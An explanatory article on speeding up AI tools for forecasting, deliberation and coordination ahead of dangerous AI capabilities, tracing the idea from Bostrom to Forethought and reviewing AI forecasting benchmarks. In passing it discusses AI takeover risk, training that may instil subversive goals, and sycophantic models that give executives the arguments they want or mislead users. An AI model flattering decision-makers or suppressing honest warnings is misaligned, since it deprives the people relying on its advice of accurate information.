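# Speeding up AI tools for forecasting, deliberation and coordination ahead of dangerous AI capabilities

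## What does it mean to speed up some AI tools ahead of others, and where did the idea come from?

Differential technological development is a strategy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Since 2024 a small group of researchers, several of them writing for the research organisation Forethought, have proposed applying this strategy within AI. They want to speed up certain uses of AI, especially those that help people foresee events, reason together and reach agreements, so that people already rely on them by the time AI systems can do the worst damage. They call this differential application development. It focuses on what people build with AI models, and on whether the people who need those tools use them, rather than on the models themselves.

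### The tools

Forecasting systems are one kind of epistemic tool, an AI tool that helps people find out what is true or likely. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a forecasting system that works like a web search. A person types in a question about the future and gets back a probability as good as one from a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. A shop owner could ask how likely a dock strike is before Christmas and order stock accordingly. AI fact-checkers are also epistemic tools. Another would be a system that graded pundits' statements and published their track records, an idea that Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, raised in a podcast with her colleague Fin Moorhouse.

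Deliberation tools help a group exchange reasons and find positions its members can share. For example, if a residents' association is split over closing a street to cars, software could collect everyone's views, identify where people actually disagree, and draft a position most of them could accept, in an evening instead of over months of meetings. An older, related tool is Pol.is, a website where participants vote on one another's statements while software maps the clusters of opinion.

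Coordination tools help parties with different interests reach and keep agreements. Moorhouse gave the everyday example of a source who wants to sell a story to a journalist. The journalist won't pay without knowing the story, but has no reason to pay once the source has told it. An AI system that both trust could read the story, tell the journalist whether the price is fair, and erase what it read. For bigger negotiations, such as a bill in Congress or a treaty, Vaintrob described a different mechanism, in which each party has an AI delegate that holds its preferences and its instructions about what to disclose. The delegates accept, reject and amend a very large number of proposals, then bring the best one back to the humans to approve or reject. Human negotiators get through only a few rounds because each new proposal takes them so much time.

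Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, groups the tools differently. It puts collective fact-checking with the epistemic tools and negotiation with the coordination tools, instead of giving deliberation its own family. It also adds risk-targeted tools, which each address a specific danger, such as automated research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) or monitoring for pandemic pathogens. On the podcast, Vaintrob called this group the "cop-out cluster", presumably because it can include work on any danger once someone finds a way to automate that work.

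### What "ahead of dangerous capabilities" means

The proposal is more about the order in which protective AI tools and dangerous capabilities arrive than about how fast they arrive. The dangerous capabilities include automating AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion (very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research). Others are helping someone make a pandemic virus, persuading people of falsehoods with more than human skill, and taking power away from people altogether. A protective tool is "ahead" only if the people whose decisions matter are using it before the capability it is meant to protect against appears. It is not enough that engineers could build it.

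Lukas Finnveden wrote in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) that it is unclear whether AI good enough to analyse a problem will, by default, come before or after AI capable of causing it. This was a reply to the common claim that future AI will help to solve the problems that AI creates. The order matters because an AI adviser on the risk of AI takeover is most useful to people who have not yet built the system that might take over.

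Another way to measure whether AI tools are ahead is to ask how good AI systems are at understanding the world for a given level of general capability, as Finnveden does in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He counts forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and contrasts them with building things, which covers coding, AI research, biological research and robots. A forecasting system that arrives a year early is a gain by calendar date, but not by Finnveden's measure if the same effort brought everything else forward by a year too.

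### From nanotechnology to d/acc

The general idea is much older than AI. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists, thinkers in Warring States China who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to cities under attack. They hoped to make aggression impractical. The modern term comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Nielsen, 2024).

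In that paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that the world probably can't stop a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance. An imperfectly enforced ban is good enough for some technologies, but for others, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be fatal. People can still affect how fast various technologies develop and possibly the order in which they arrive. He therefore defined differential technological development as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

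Bostrom's examples came from nanotechnology and biotechnology. He argued that defences against nanotechnological attack should be in place before many independent powers can carry one out, because a technology is extremely hard to contain once many parties have it. In biotechnology, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. He considered developments neutral if they helped attackers and defenders equally, unless they came from countries "we identify as responsible".

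In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. He wrote that people would have to face superintelligence's own dangers sooner or later anyway. The recent proposals keep his reasoning about sequence, but they call for the good advice to come first, from AI that is not yet dangerous. In the same passage, Bostrom also recommended intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance, on the grounds that they could make people smarter individually and collectively and make necessary regulation easier to enforce. The case for epistemic and coordination tools rests on recognisably the same thinking, though nobody proposed a programme of them until more than twenty years later.

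For a long time the idea stayed among people who already worried about such risks. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) wrote *Differential technology development* to restate it for governments, research funders, philanthropists and companies. When they announced the preprint, they credited Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* and said that discussion had so far stayed within "a limited community". They modelled their approach on climate policy, where governments have advanced low-emission technologies to limit the harm from older ones. They observed that most work on responsible innovation tries to shape one technology at a time, and proposed looking across a whole portfolio for technologies that lower the risk from others. Some of these defend against a harm, while others make the risky technology itself safer or replace it with a less risky substitute.

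The restatement is also more cautious than the original. The approach is useful only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and *Differential technology development* claims only that both are "sometimes viable". An early version of the paper was subtitled "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks". The December 2023 version calls the principle "an innovation governance consideration", one lens to use alongside others.

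Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a much larger audience and made it more political. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) replied to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which called for faster technological progress in nearly every area. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He called his position d/acc, where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He credited the core idea to the literature on differential technology development and pointed readers to the 2022 paper from Oxford.

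Two ideas in d/acc were new. The first was that protection should not depend on giving more power to a central authority. Bostrom had been willing to recommend surveillance and to favour technological superiority for responsible countries. In *d/acc* (2025), his follow-up a year later, Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The second was to include tools for public reasoning. Buterin added "info defence" to physical, biological and cyber defence, for situations in which reasonable people may not agree on who the attacker is. His leading example was Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on Twitter (now X), which displays notes that users from across the political spectrum approve of, rather than simply the most popular ones. The follow-up adds that tools for hostile settings, like Community Notes, and tools for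 fairly cooperative ones, like Pol.is, rest on very similar ideas. It also praises prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as an estimate of probability, as useful in both settings.

A related label, def/acc, also emphasises defence but is less tied to decentralisation. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, mentioned a def/acc programme at the start-up investor EF when it interviewed Buterin. Vaintrob considers her project similar in spirit to both labels but narrower, because it deals only with AI and aims at the most serious risks rather than at defending society in general.

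### From whole technologies to uses of AI

Bostrom and Sandbrink's group both wrote about the order in which whole technologies are developed, such as vaccines before bioweapons. The later authors treated AI as many technologies, whose order people might also influence.

Finnveden's list of project ideas for Forethought, dated 3 January 2024, applied the idea to epistemic tools. It proposed "differentially accelerating" AI for forecasting, for philosophy and for spotting dishonest persuasion, and it gave equal weight to getting people to use such systems and trust them only as far as they deserve. In his second essay for Forethought, dated 23 August 2024, Finnveden looked for projects with lasting effects, which meant work that more computing power won't make redundant and that industry has little reason to do by itself. Other work risks swamping, where better general models or commercial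 investment overtake it and it loses its effect. He also urged early demonstrations to AI companies and governments, since they will have the best access to frontier systems and will make many of the important decisions.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt widened the agenda on 14 March 2025. Their paper for Forethought put coordination tools and risk-targeted tools beside the epistemic ones, and went through the practical means of speeding any of them up:

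- collecting specialised data and building tests of performance
- writing the software around a model that makes it good at a given task
- persuading whoever controls large amounts of computing power to spend some of it on these uses
- removing obstacles to adoption, such as poor interfaces or a lack of trust.

They suggested that perhaps 30 per cent of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

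In September of that year, 80,000 Hours published *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), a problem profile that introduced the agenda to people choosing a career. It presented the tools as a way to cope with an AI transition that might "compress a century of progress in a decade". In a forum post, Zershaaneh Qureshi described the profile as an introductory resource and said the pitfalls it covers include the chance that someone would have built the tools anyway.

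The design sketches that Forethought published on 5 February 2026 give software developers a starting point for building the tools, whereas the earlier texts explain why a kind of tool would help. The sketches describe nineteen possible products in five groups, with mock-ups of what a user might see. The products include a background assistant that warns people when they are about to do something they might regret, and an arbitrator that settles disputes quickly and cheaply.

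### Applications and paradigms

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt regard their proposal as one of four parts of a larger strategy that they call differential AI development. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) divides the strategy by whether an effort speeds developments up or slows them down, and by whether it acts on applications or on paradigms, meaning the basic ways of building AI systems. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt chose to speed up applications. They still see a place for slowing down dangerous developments, which was half of Bostrom's definition, but they rate it as less promising and less neglected.

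Suppose a team takes an existing language model, gathers thousands of forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known, and improves the surrounding software until the system forecasts well. That team has sped up an application without trying to change how anyone designs or trains the next generation of models.

Someone who favours a safer paradigm does try to change that. The appendices give the example of preferring scaffolded language-model agents to agents trained end to end. In a scaffolded agent, ordinary software divides a job into steps, passes each step to a language model and carries the written output to the next one, so people can read much of how the agent reached its result. End-to-end training adjusts the whole agent according to how well it performs, and its inner workings may stay obscure. The Forethought authors also suspect that reinforcement learning, which rewards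 a system for its behaviour, is more likely to instil subversive goals than methods that put no direct pressure on the system's top-level planning.

They find work on paradigms attractive because what people build tomorrow depends on today's foundations, so a well-timed push could have lasting effects. Paradigms also seem to differ greatly in how safe and transparent they are.

Their doubts are mostly practical. The technology itself may largely determine which paradigm wins, whatever anyone prefers. Rich companies tend to develop the dominant paradigms, so backing a rival could be prohibitively expensive. The realistic option, they think, may be to make sure a promising young approach gets enough money for a serious trial, rather than to keep funding one that would already have succeeded if it was going to. They also worry that advancing a paradigm could speed up AI as a whole more than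 working on a particular application would. Another reason is that paradigms are a little outside Vaintrob's "wheelhouse", as she said on the podcast.

According to the appendices, the line is blurry because an application of one generation of AI sometimes becomes the foundation for the next. Some tools also depend on the paradigm beneath them. For example, epistemic tools that trace a claim back to its source would be easier to build if developers adopted methods that kept better track of where a model's data came from.

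## How could having a tool a few months earlier reduce the risk of catastrophe?

An effort to speed up an AI tool is unlikely to gain much time. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in their Forethought paper, find it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key application forward by decades. For the most obviously profitable applications they think the gain might be only weeks or months, and for neglected ones many months or perhaps years. The case for trying anyway has four premises, which come mostly from their paper and from Finnveden's essays:

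1. Many catastrophes would be mistakes that almost nobody wanted.
2. Better foresight, and better ways of reaching agreement, would prevent some of those mistakes.
3. People can change whether the tools that provide these things arrive before or after the danger.
4. When AI is progressing fast, a small change in timing can make a large difference.

The conclusion needs all four, and some have better support than others.

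### Mistakes that nobody wanted

In an August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden says he thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", a tennis term for points that players lose through their own mistakes rather than an opponent's good shot. His reason is that the vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, but many of them underestimate the risk. He thinks most of the risk of human extinction also comes from unforced errors, and strongly suspects that the people who don't want extinction could stop the few who do.

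Finnveden also says that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover risk. (People are well calibrated if the things they call 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten.) This is a personal judgement, which he calls his subjective probability. It also assumes that beliefs have already improved, so it is closer to an upper limit on what better beliefs could achieve than to an estimate of what any tool would achieve. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10 per cent and accurate beliefs would reduce it to 5 per cent. A tool that took decision-makers a fifth of the way to accurate beliefs might then reduce the chance by about 1 percentage point.

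Raymond Douglas (2025), a researcher at ACS, starts from the same premise in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. He writes that basically nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it themselves, it will be because they weren't good enough at acting together, steering their institutions or working out what is true. A commenter on the post objected that this leaves out a lot. People might fail to understand some crucial scientific fact in time, or it might be extremely hard to predict what a process will do once someone has started it. Epistemic tools would help least with the second problem. If nobody can predict the result, even the best forecasting system can only warn people that they don't know, which is useful but much easier to ignore than a specific forecast.

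Some catastrophes wouldn't be mistakes, such as a small group deliberately using AI to seize power. Douglas adds that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI, because automated research might produce medical advances soon enough to save them or their families. More accurate beliefs wouldn't change their minds, because they disagree with others about values. The premise is therefore plausible for "many" catastrophes, but not for all of them.

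### From seeing a danger to avoiding it

Forethought compares humanity to a crew who land on an unknown planet and open the airlock to see what it's like outside. If they survive, it will be through luck rather than wisdom. An instrument for testing the air would help them only if they had it before opening the airlock and believed the reading.

Decision-makers might well not believe a tool's forecast. Finnveden argues that political and self-serving incentives make people's beliefs today less accurate than the available evidence and expertise would allow, and he doesn't expect those incentives to go away by themselves. A company whose revenue depends on releasing a model, for example, has a reason to doubt any forecast that the release is dangerous. But Finnveden thinks people often choose to learn the truth when someone presents the choice clearly. If he is right, a tool that makes strong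 evidence hard to dismiss could change decisions a lot, while one that only makes a probability estimate slightly more accurate may change them very little.

Foresight also isn't enough when rivals are racing, so the argument depends on coordination tools as well as epistemic ones. Suppose two AI companies both believe it would be safer to slow down, but neither will do it alone because the other would take the lead. Better forecasts would only confirm what both already think. They need an agreement and a way to check that both are keeping it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak sensitive information.

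Having the tools early may make people more willing to use them. Finnveden suggests that people more readily support a new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm what they believe, and may oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them. A system that starts making forecasts earlier also has longer to build a record that others can check. A government deciding whether to trust an AI system's warning would have far more evidence after three years of scored predictions than after three weeks.

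### Can anyone change the order?

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) suggests that the order of AI's large effects on the world "might be pretty malleable". Technical requirements limit what can come first, but the order also depends on who invests in what, how quickly people adopt each technology and whether anyone objects. Funders and developers can influence all of these.

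Finnveden suggests that people could improve AI's understanding of the world without equally improving its ability to build things, because the two call for different methods. Engineers can usually test a technology against reality, describe it with precise mathematics and work on one part at a time. Someone who advises on a treaty has to combine messy evidence from many fields, correct for political bias and often wait a long time to find out whether the advice was good. Finnveden notes exceptions to each of these contrasts.

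The same contrast suggests that the default order may be bad. AI developers make the fastest progress where they can give a system plenty of clear feedback. It is easier to check whether a system has developed a powerful new technology than whether it correctly predicted that releasing the technology would be a disaster.

These are reasons to expect that the order can change, not examples of someone changing it. They are most convincing when the tool and the danger would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a few months of extra effort could plausibly reverse a gap of a few months but not one of ten years.

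### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people expect a tool to arrive 3 months after the danger it protects against, but nobody can predict either date well. Suppose also that the gap between the two dates follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 months and a standard deviation of 12 months. The tool then has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within one standard deviation of the mean, which is between 9 months before the danger and 15 months after it.

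Write g for the expected delay, s for the speed-up and σ for the standard deviation, all in months. Then

chance that the tool comes first = Φ((s − g) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Without any speed-up the chance is Φ(−3/12), or about 40 per cent. A 3-month speed-up raises it to Φ(0), which is 50 per cent. If having the tool first removes 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk, then a 10-point better chance of having it first is worth about 0.1 percentage points. That is one catastrophe avoided in every thousand such situations.

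The same 3-month speed-up can be worth far more or far less, depending on the expected delay and how uncertain it is:

| Expected delay | Standard deviation | Chance the tool comes first by default | Chance with a 3-month speed-up | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| 3 months | 4 months | 23% | 50% | 27 |
| 15 months | 12 months | 11% | 16% | 5 |
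| 15 months | 4 months | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The value of speeding up a tool depends on whether the expected gap between its arrival and that of the dangerous capability is small compared with the uncertainty about that gap. If people can predict both dates to within a few months, a 3-month speed-up achieves almost nothing for a tool due 15 months after the capability, or for one due 15 months before it, which would arrive in time anyway. Funders who have no idea which will come first can still expect a speed-up to help, because the two dates might be close. The third row shows a gain of 5 points in this case.

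The example assumes that a tool provides its full benefit if it arrives at any time before the danger, but people need time to use a tool before it helps them. If they need 6 months, the default chance of having it early enough falls from 40 per cent to 23 per cent, and a 3-month speed-up raises it to 31 per cent, a gain of 8 percentage points rather than 10. The example also assumes that speeding up the tool doesn't bring the danger forward too.

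A speed-up can be worth having even if it doesn't last. In their appendices for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that strong and lasting boosts will be hard to achieve because of swamping. But they argue that even a short-lived lead may be vital if people have the tool while they are dealing with a major challenge. They also think an early lead could compound for a while, which would extend the period in which it might matter.

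### Why delay costs more as progress quickens

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 months. If officials start using a tool 12 months after it becomes possible, that length will have grown eightfold in the meantime. For example, if the best systems could do an hour's work when the tool became possible, they could do a full working day's by the time officials used it. Over the same 12 months, task length would grow a little over threefold with a doubling time of 7 months, and sixteenfold with a doubling time of 3 months. Task length isn't a measure of danger, but growth on this scale suggests how much the situation might change before a tool reaches the people it was meant for.

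Faster progress also brings the dates of different capabilities closer together, which makes a speed-up of fixed length more valuable. If everything in the worked example happened three times as fast, the tool would be due 1 month after the danger, with a standard deviation of 4 months. Without a speed-up, it would still have a 40 per cent chance of coming first. But a 3-month speed-up would raise the chance to 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original example.

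However, institutions may not speed up as the technology does. For example, a tool might become possible, on average, at the same time as the danger, and officials might take 12 months to adopt it. If the gap between the two dates has a standard deviation of 12 months, they have a 16 per cent chance of using the tool in time. If the standard deviation is 4 months, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Shortening the adoption lag would then do much more good than inventing the tool slightly sooner.

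New techniques can take a long time to be adopted where mistakes do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* cites a list of about fifty uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior and make decisions about them, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of them relied on statistical techniques that were decades old.

### Three paths to advanced AI

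Whether the race is close depends partly on what else AI does first. Forethought illustrates this with three hypothetical paths and argues that people should prepare differently for each.

On the path it calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. The world suddenly faces superintelligent agents, possibly outside anyone's control, with much the same institutions as today. People who knew they were on this path should prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown to lengthen the critical period. They could leave most other problems until superintelligent AI could help. General forecasting and deliberation tools would have little time to spread, so risk-targeted tools look more useful here.

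But Forethought considers this path unusually dangerous. If it is fairly likely but not inevitable, speeding up uses of AI that are far removed from research leading to superintelligence could help people leave it.

The turbocharged economy is a more gradual path. AI systems take on larger and larger tasks across many industries, and people learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. Research of all kinds speeds up but still needs humans. Some people become extremely rich while many others lose their jobs. The intelligence explosion comes later, and by then governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may be in power. Forethought suggests building technical and legal frameworks for AI agents, and helping liberal governments stay relevant and legitimate. This path would leave more time to introduce the tools, but the institutions that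 ought to use them might be in turmoil.

If epistemic tools come first, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it becomes a powerful independent agent. Forethought compares AI in this role to infrastructure, because it would work in the background and other things would depend on it. Anyone who used the right systems would understand the strategic situation better than anyone can today, and large groups might be able to deliberate together. People should then lay the groundwork for ambitious coordination and rely less on plans that assume decision-making will work as it does today. They should also prepare for failures, such as AI assistants that mislead large numbers of their users. Supporters of epistemic, deliberation and coordination tools are trying to make this path more likely.

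Forethought argues that today's AI systems already seem close to the kind that could cause large changes other than the silent intelligence explosion, which many people who worry about AI concentrate on. It adds that technology rarely advances in huge jumps, and that people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. The work can also be divided over time, because only people alive before an early change can influence it, while those who deal with later changes may have huge amounts of AI labour to help them.

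None of this shows which path the world is on. Forethought says it is more confident that the order matters than it is in its tentative views about what the order will be.

### Societal uplift

Douglas takes the idea much further and proposes making civilisation coherent enough not to destroy itself, while keeping it anchored to what is good. He thinks the second condition is harder to meet, because a dictatorship or a misaligned AI could also impose coherence. He believes that if people became good enough at reasoning together, coordinating and controlling their institutions, they could largely eliminate the existential risks they create. As AI becomes more dangerous, it should also make radical improvements in all three possible. He concludes that societal uplift might deserve even higher priority than technical work on alignment.

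*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* lists several advantages of working on these tools: small improvements are useful in themselves, people can build many of the tools without anyone's permission, and progress tends to reinforce itself. In the extreme case, a society that could reliably agree to hold off building AI systems that require alignment wouldn't have to solve the alignment problem until it was ready to build them.

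But Douglas also expects serious difficulties. Governments would probably need more power to prevent misuse of AI, and citizens would need more power over governments. He thinks there may even be a "civilizational alignment problem", because people are already far from perfect at keeping institutions open to correction and true to their purposes.

One commenter compared the proposal with the internet. Someone who heard about the internet in 1980 would probably have expected it to bring unprecedented coordination and sensible decisions, and in practice it wasn't great at either. Language models might similarly make things better and worse at once. Douglas, in what appears to be his own reply, agreed that this was the likely default, but saw some advantages over the internet case:

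- The dangers are more obvious and pressing, and the head of a leading AI company is more likely to worry about causing extinction than the head of a social media company is to worry about harming the world.
- Few people control the most powerful AI, which may make it easier to steer.
- Much of the benefit would come from helping a limited number of powerful decision-makers, rather than the whole population.

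These points are more persuasive for tools aimed at governments and AI companies than for tools that would have to improve public debate in general. The concentration of power also has a drawback, since those few people could decide not to use the tools.

### Advice against an intelligence explosion

Other supporters hope more specifically for a way to avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Suppose decision-makers rely on AI advisers to analyse policy, and these advisers are very capable but not superhuman, and aligned well enough to give honest advice. If current plans were likely to lead to an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, good advisers should notice this, understand the danger and recommend against it. Governments and companies that trusted the advice could then agree to slow down until they knew how to proceed safely.

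Humans have been giving this warning for years, so the argument depends on AI advisers being more convincing than people. They might be, if they had a long record of accurate advice on other subjects and if rival companies and countries all received the same warning from systems they had chosen themselves. Building that record takes time, which is one of the clearer reasons to have such advisers months or years before the decision.

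AI companies could prevent this from working. They have a commercial reason to train their models not to express concern about AI development. Even without this intention, training often makes models tell users what they want to hear, so an executive who wants to speed up AI development might get a well-written argument for doing so.

The advice might also reach only some of the decision-makers who matter. Trustworthy advice could give companies the confidence to hold back together if each would rather do so as long as the others do. But if one company's advisers are less cautious, or its managers ignore them, it may race ahead and make the others feel they have to follow. Even with good advisers, companies would therefore still need coordination tools, or a shared institution that rivals trusted to settle disagreements between their systems.

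### Too little time, or too high a bar

All of this takes time, and a fast takeoff might not leave any. If AI goes from useful to superhuman within weeks, there won't be a period when it can advise people well but can't yet overpower them. Several hopeful accounts just assume a slower takeoff. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, for example, assumes a gradual takeoff in which several parties hold power, at least for the next few years.

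A commenter put the same problem to Douglas. He again appears to be the one who replied, accepting that his approach fails "if takeoff is really fast" but arguing that people could get much more out of the models they already have. He suggested that Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, might be good enough for tools that need to reach nearly everyone. Tools for making international agreements or overseeing AI laboratories might need more advanced capabilities, but relatively few people would have to adopt them.

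This partly answers the objection, because it suggests that a useful tool needn't wait for the capabilities that make AI dangerous, so people could have some protection even before a sudden takeoff. This answer doesn't apply to tools that depend on models much closer to the dangerous ones. Uncertainty about takeoff speed is a reason to discount the benefit rather than dismiss it. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a takeoff so fast that the tools make no difference, the 0.1-point gain in the worked example falls to 0.05. The possibility of a fast takeoff is also a reason to favour getting existing tools into use now over designing better ones for models that don't exist yet.

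Society might also be unable to reach the level of competence it needs, a challenge Douglas raises himself. One commenter worried that reaching it would take so much coordination that individuals would become little more than drones. Douglas thought this was possible but unlikely, because unless the world turns out to be extremely vulnerable, people would only have to rule out a fairly small number of actions. Another commenter doubted that any level of competence would make humanity safe for good, since new problems will keep appearing. Douglas agreed, and said the feasible goal is a tipping point beyond which society can keep solving problems as they come up.

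If a tipping point exists and society is far below it, small improvements could achieve very little, just as a 3-month speed-up achieves very little when a tool is 15 months behind. This is a serious problem for societal uplift as a complete strategy, but less serious for the more modest claim that better tools would prevent some mistakes. If a company's board delays one dangerous release because it trusts a forecast, it has reduced the risk even if the rest of society is no wiser.

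## How good are AI forecasting tools now?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as excellent human forecasters, though in mid-2025 they were clearly worse. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and from tournaments on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. There is much less evidence on the questions that matter most to the case for these tools, such as what a new policy would change or how quickly AI will progress.

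### From a vague question to a probability

People rarely ask forecasting questions in a form that can be scored. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) for strategic awareness give the example "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" A forecasting system first has to turn this into questions with definite answers, such as whether a British company will have a model in the top ten of a particular leaderboard on a given date. It may use several, because each captures only part of what the user meant, and its answer should explain how they differ from the original question.

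Next, the system looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If half of the comparable disputes at a port ended in a strike, 50 per cent is a sensible starting point for the next dispute. The system then searches for evidence that this case is different.

Cassi AI's system was the highest-ranked AI on ForecastBench in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves up-to-date material and filters out anything old or irrelevant. Several language models make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

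A much simpler design also works fairly well. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describe bots that search the internet and then give a language model a prompt of about thirty lines. The prompt contains instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how events might lead to a yes or a no. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. Each bot does this five times and combines the results.

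Many systems finish with a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which adjusts new probabilities based on how past ones compared with what happened. If events that a system forecast at 80 per cent have happened 90 per cent of the time, the correction raises its future 80 per cent forecasts.

### Scoring forecasts

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

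Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Suppose a system makes these three forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock strike | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Rise in interest rates | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
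| Fuel shortage | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The average is 0.31. The system would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time, which always scores 0.25. Its first two forecasts were good, but confident mistakes raise the Brier score sharply.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, is only part of accuracy. A good forecaster also has to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament for bots, 33 per cent of the yes/no questions resolved yes. A bot that answered 33 per cent to every one would have been perfectly calibrated overall but almost useless, with a Brier score of 0.22.

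Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, because some questions are much easier than others. For example, anyone can get a score near 0 by forecasting that the sun will rise.

### The first serious attempts

In 2024, two groups of researchers found that language models were approaching the accuracy of crowds of human forecasters. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news articles, had models reason about them and combined the resulting forecasts. They tested it on 914 yes/no questions from forecasting platforms, all published after the models' training data ended. The system's Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowds (lower is better).

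In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues put 31 yes/no questions from a three-month Metaculus tournament to twelve language models and took the median forecast for each. The accuracy of these medians wasn't statistically different from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters, although with 31 questions even a fairly large difference would be hard to detect. The models' forecasts also averaged well over 50 per cent, even though the outcomes were split almost evenly between yes and no.

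Superforecasters are harder for AI models to beat than a crowd that anyone can join. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that the best model it tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The general public had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year.

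### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a model can't have picked up the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are due.

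AI systems reached the superforecasters' level slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a gap of 0.017 Brier points and projected that it would close in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard covering only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

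"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap. The institute describes them as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

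The superforecasters' predictions also date from July 2024 and cover questions the newest models were not tested on, so the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty to compare the two groups. It accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they would normally forecast and update as a team. In the randomised trials that Good Judgment cites, teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable because ForecastBench compares AI with skilled people who didn't use some of their best methods.

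Its other objection is that some systems may be repeating market prices rather than forecasting. ForecastBench includes the price from ten days before the deadline with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis that uses the benchmark's published data and code, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the price unchanged. None did demonstrably better once the analysis allowed for running 527 tests.

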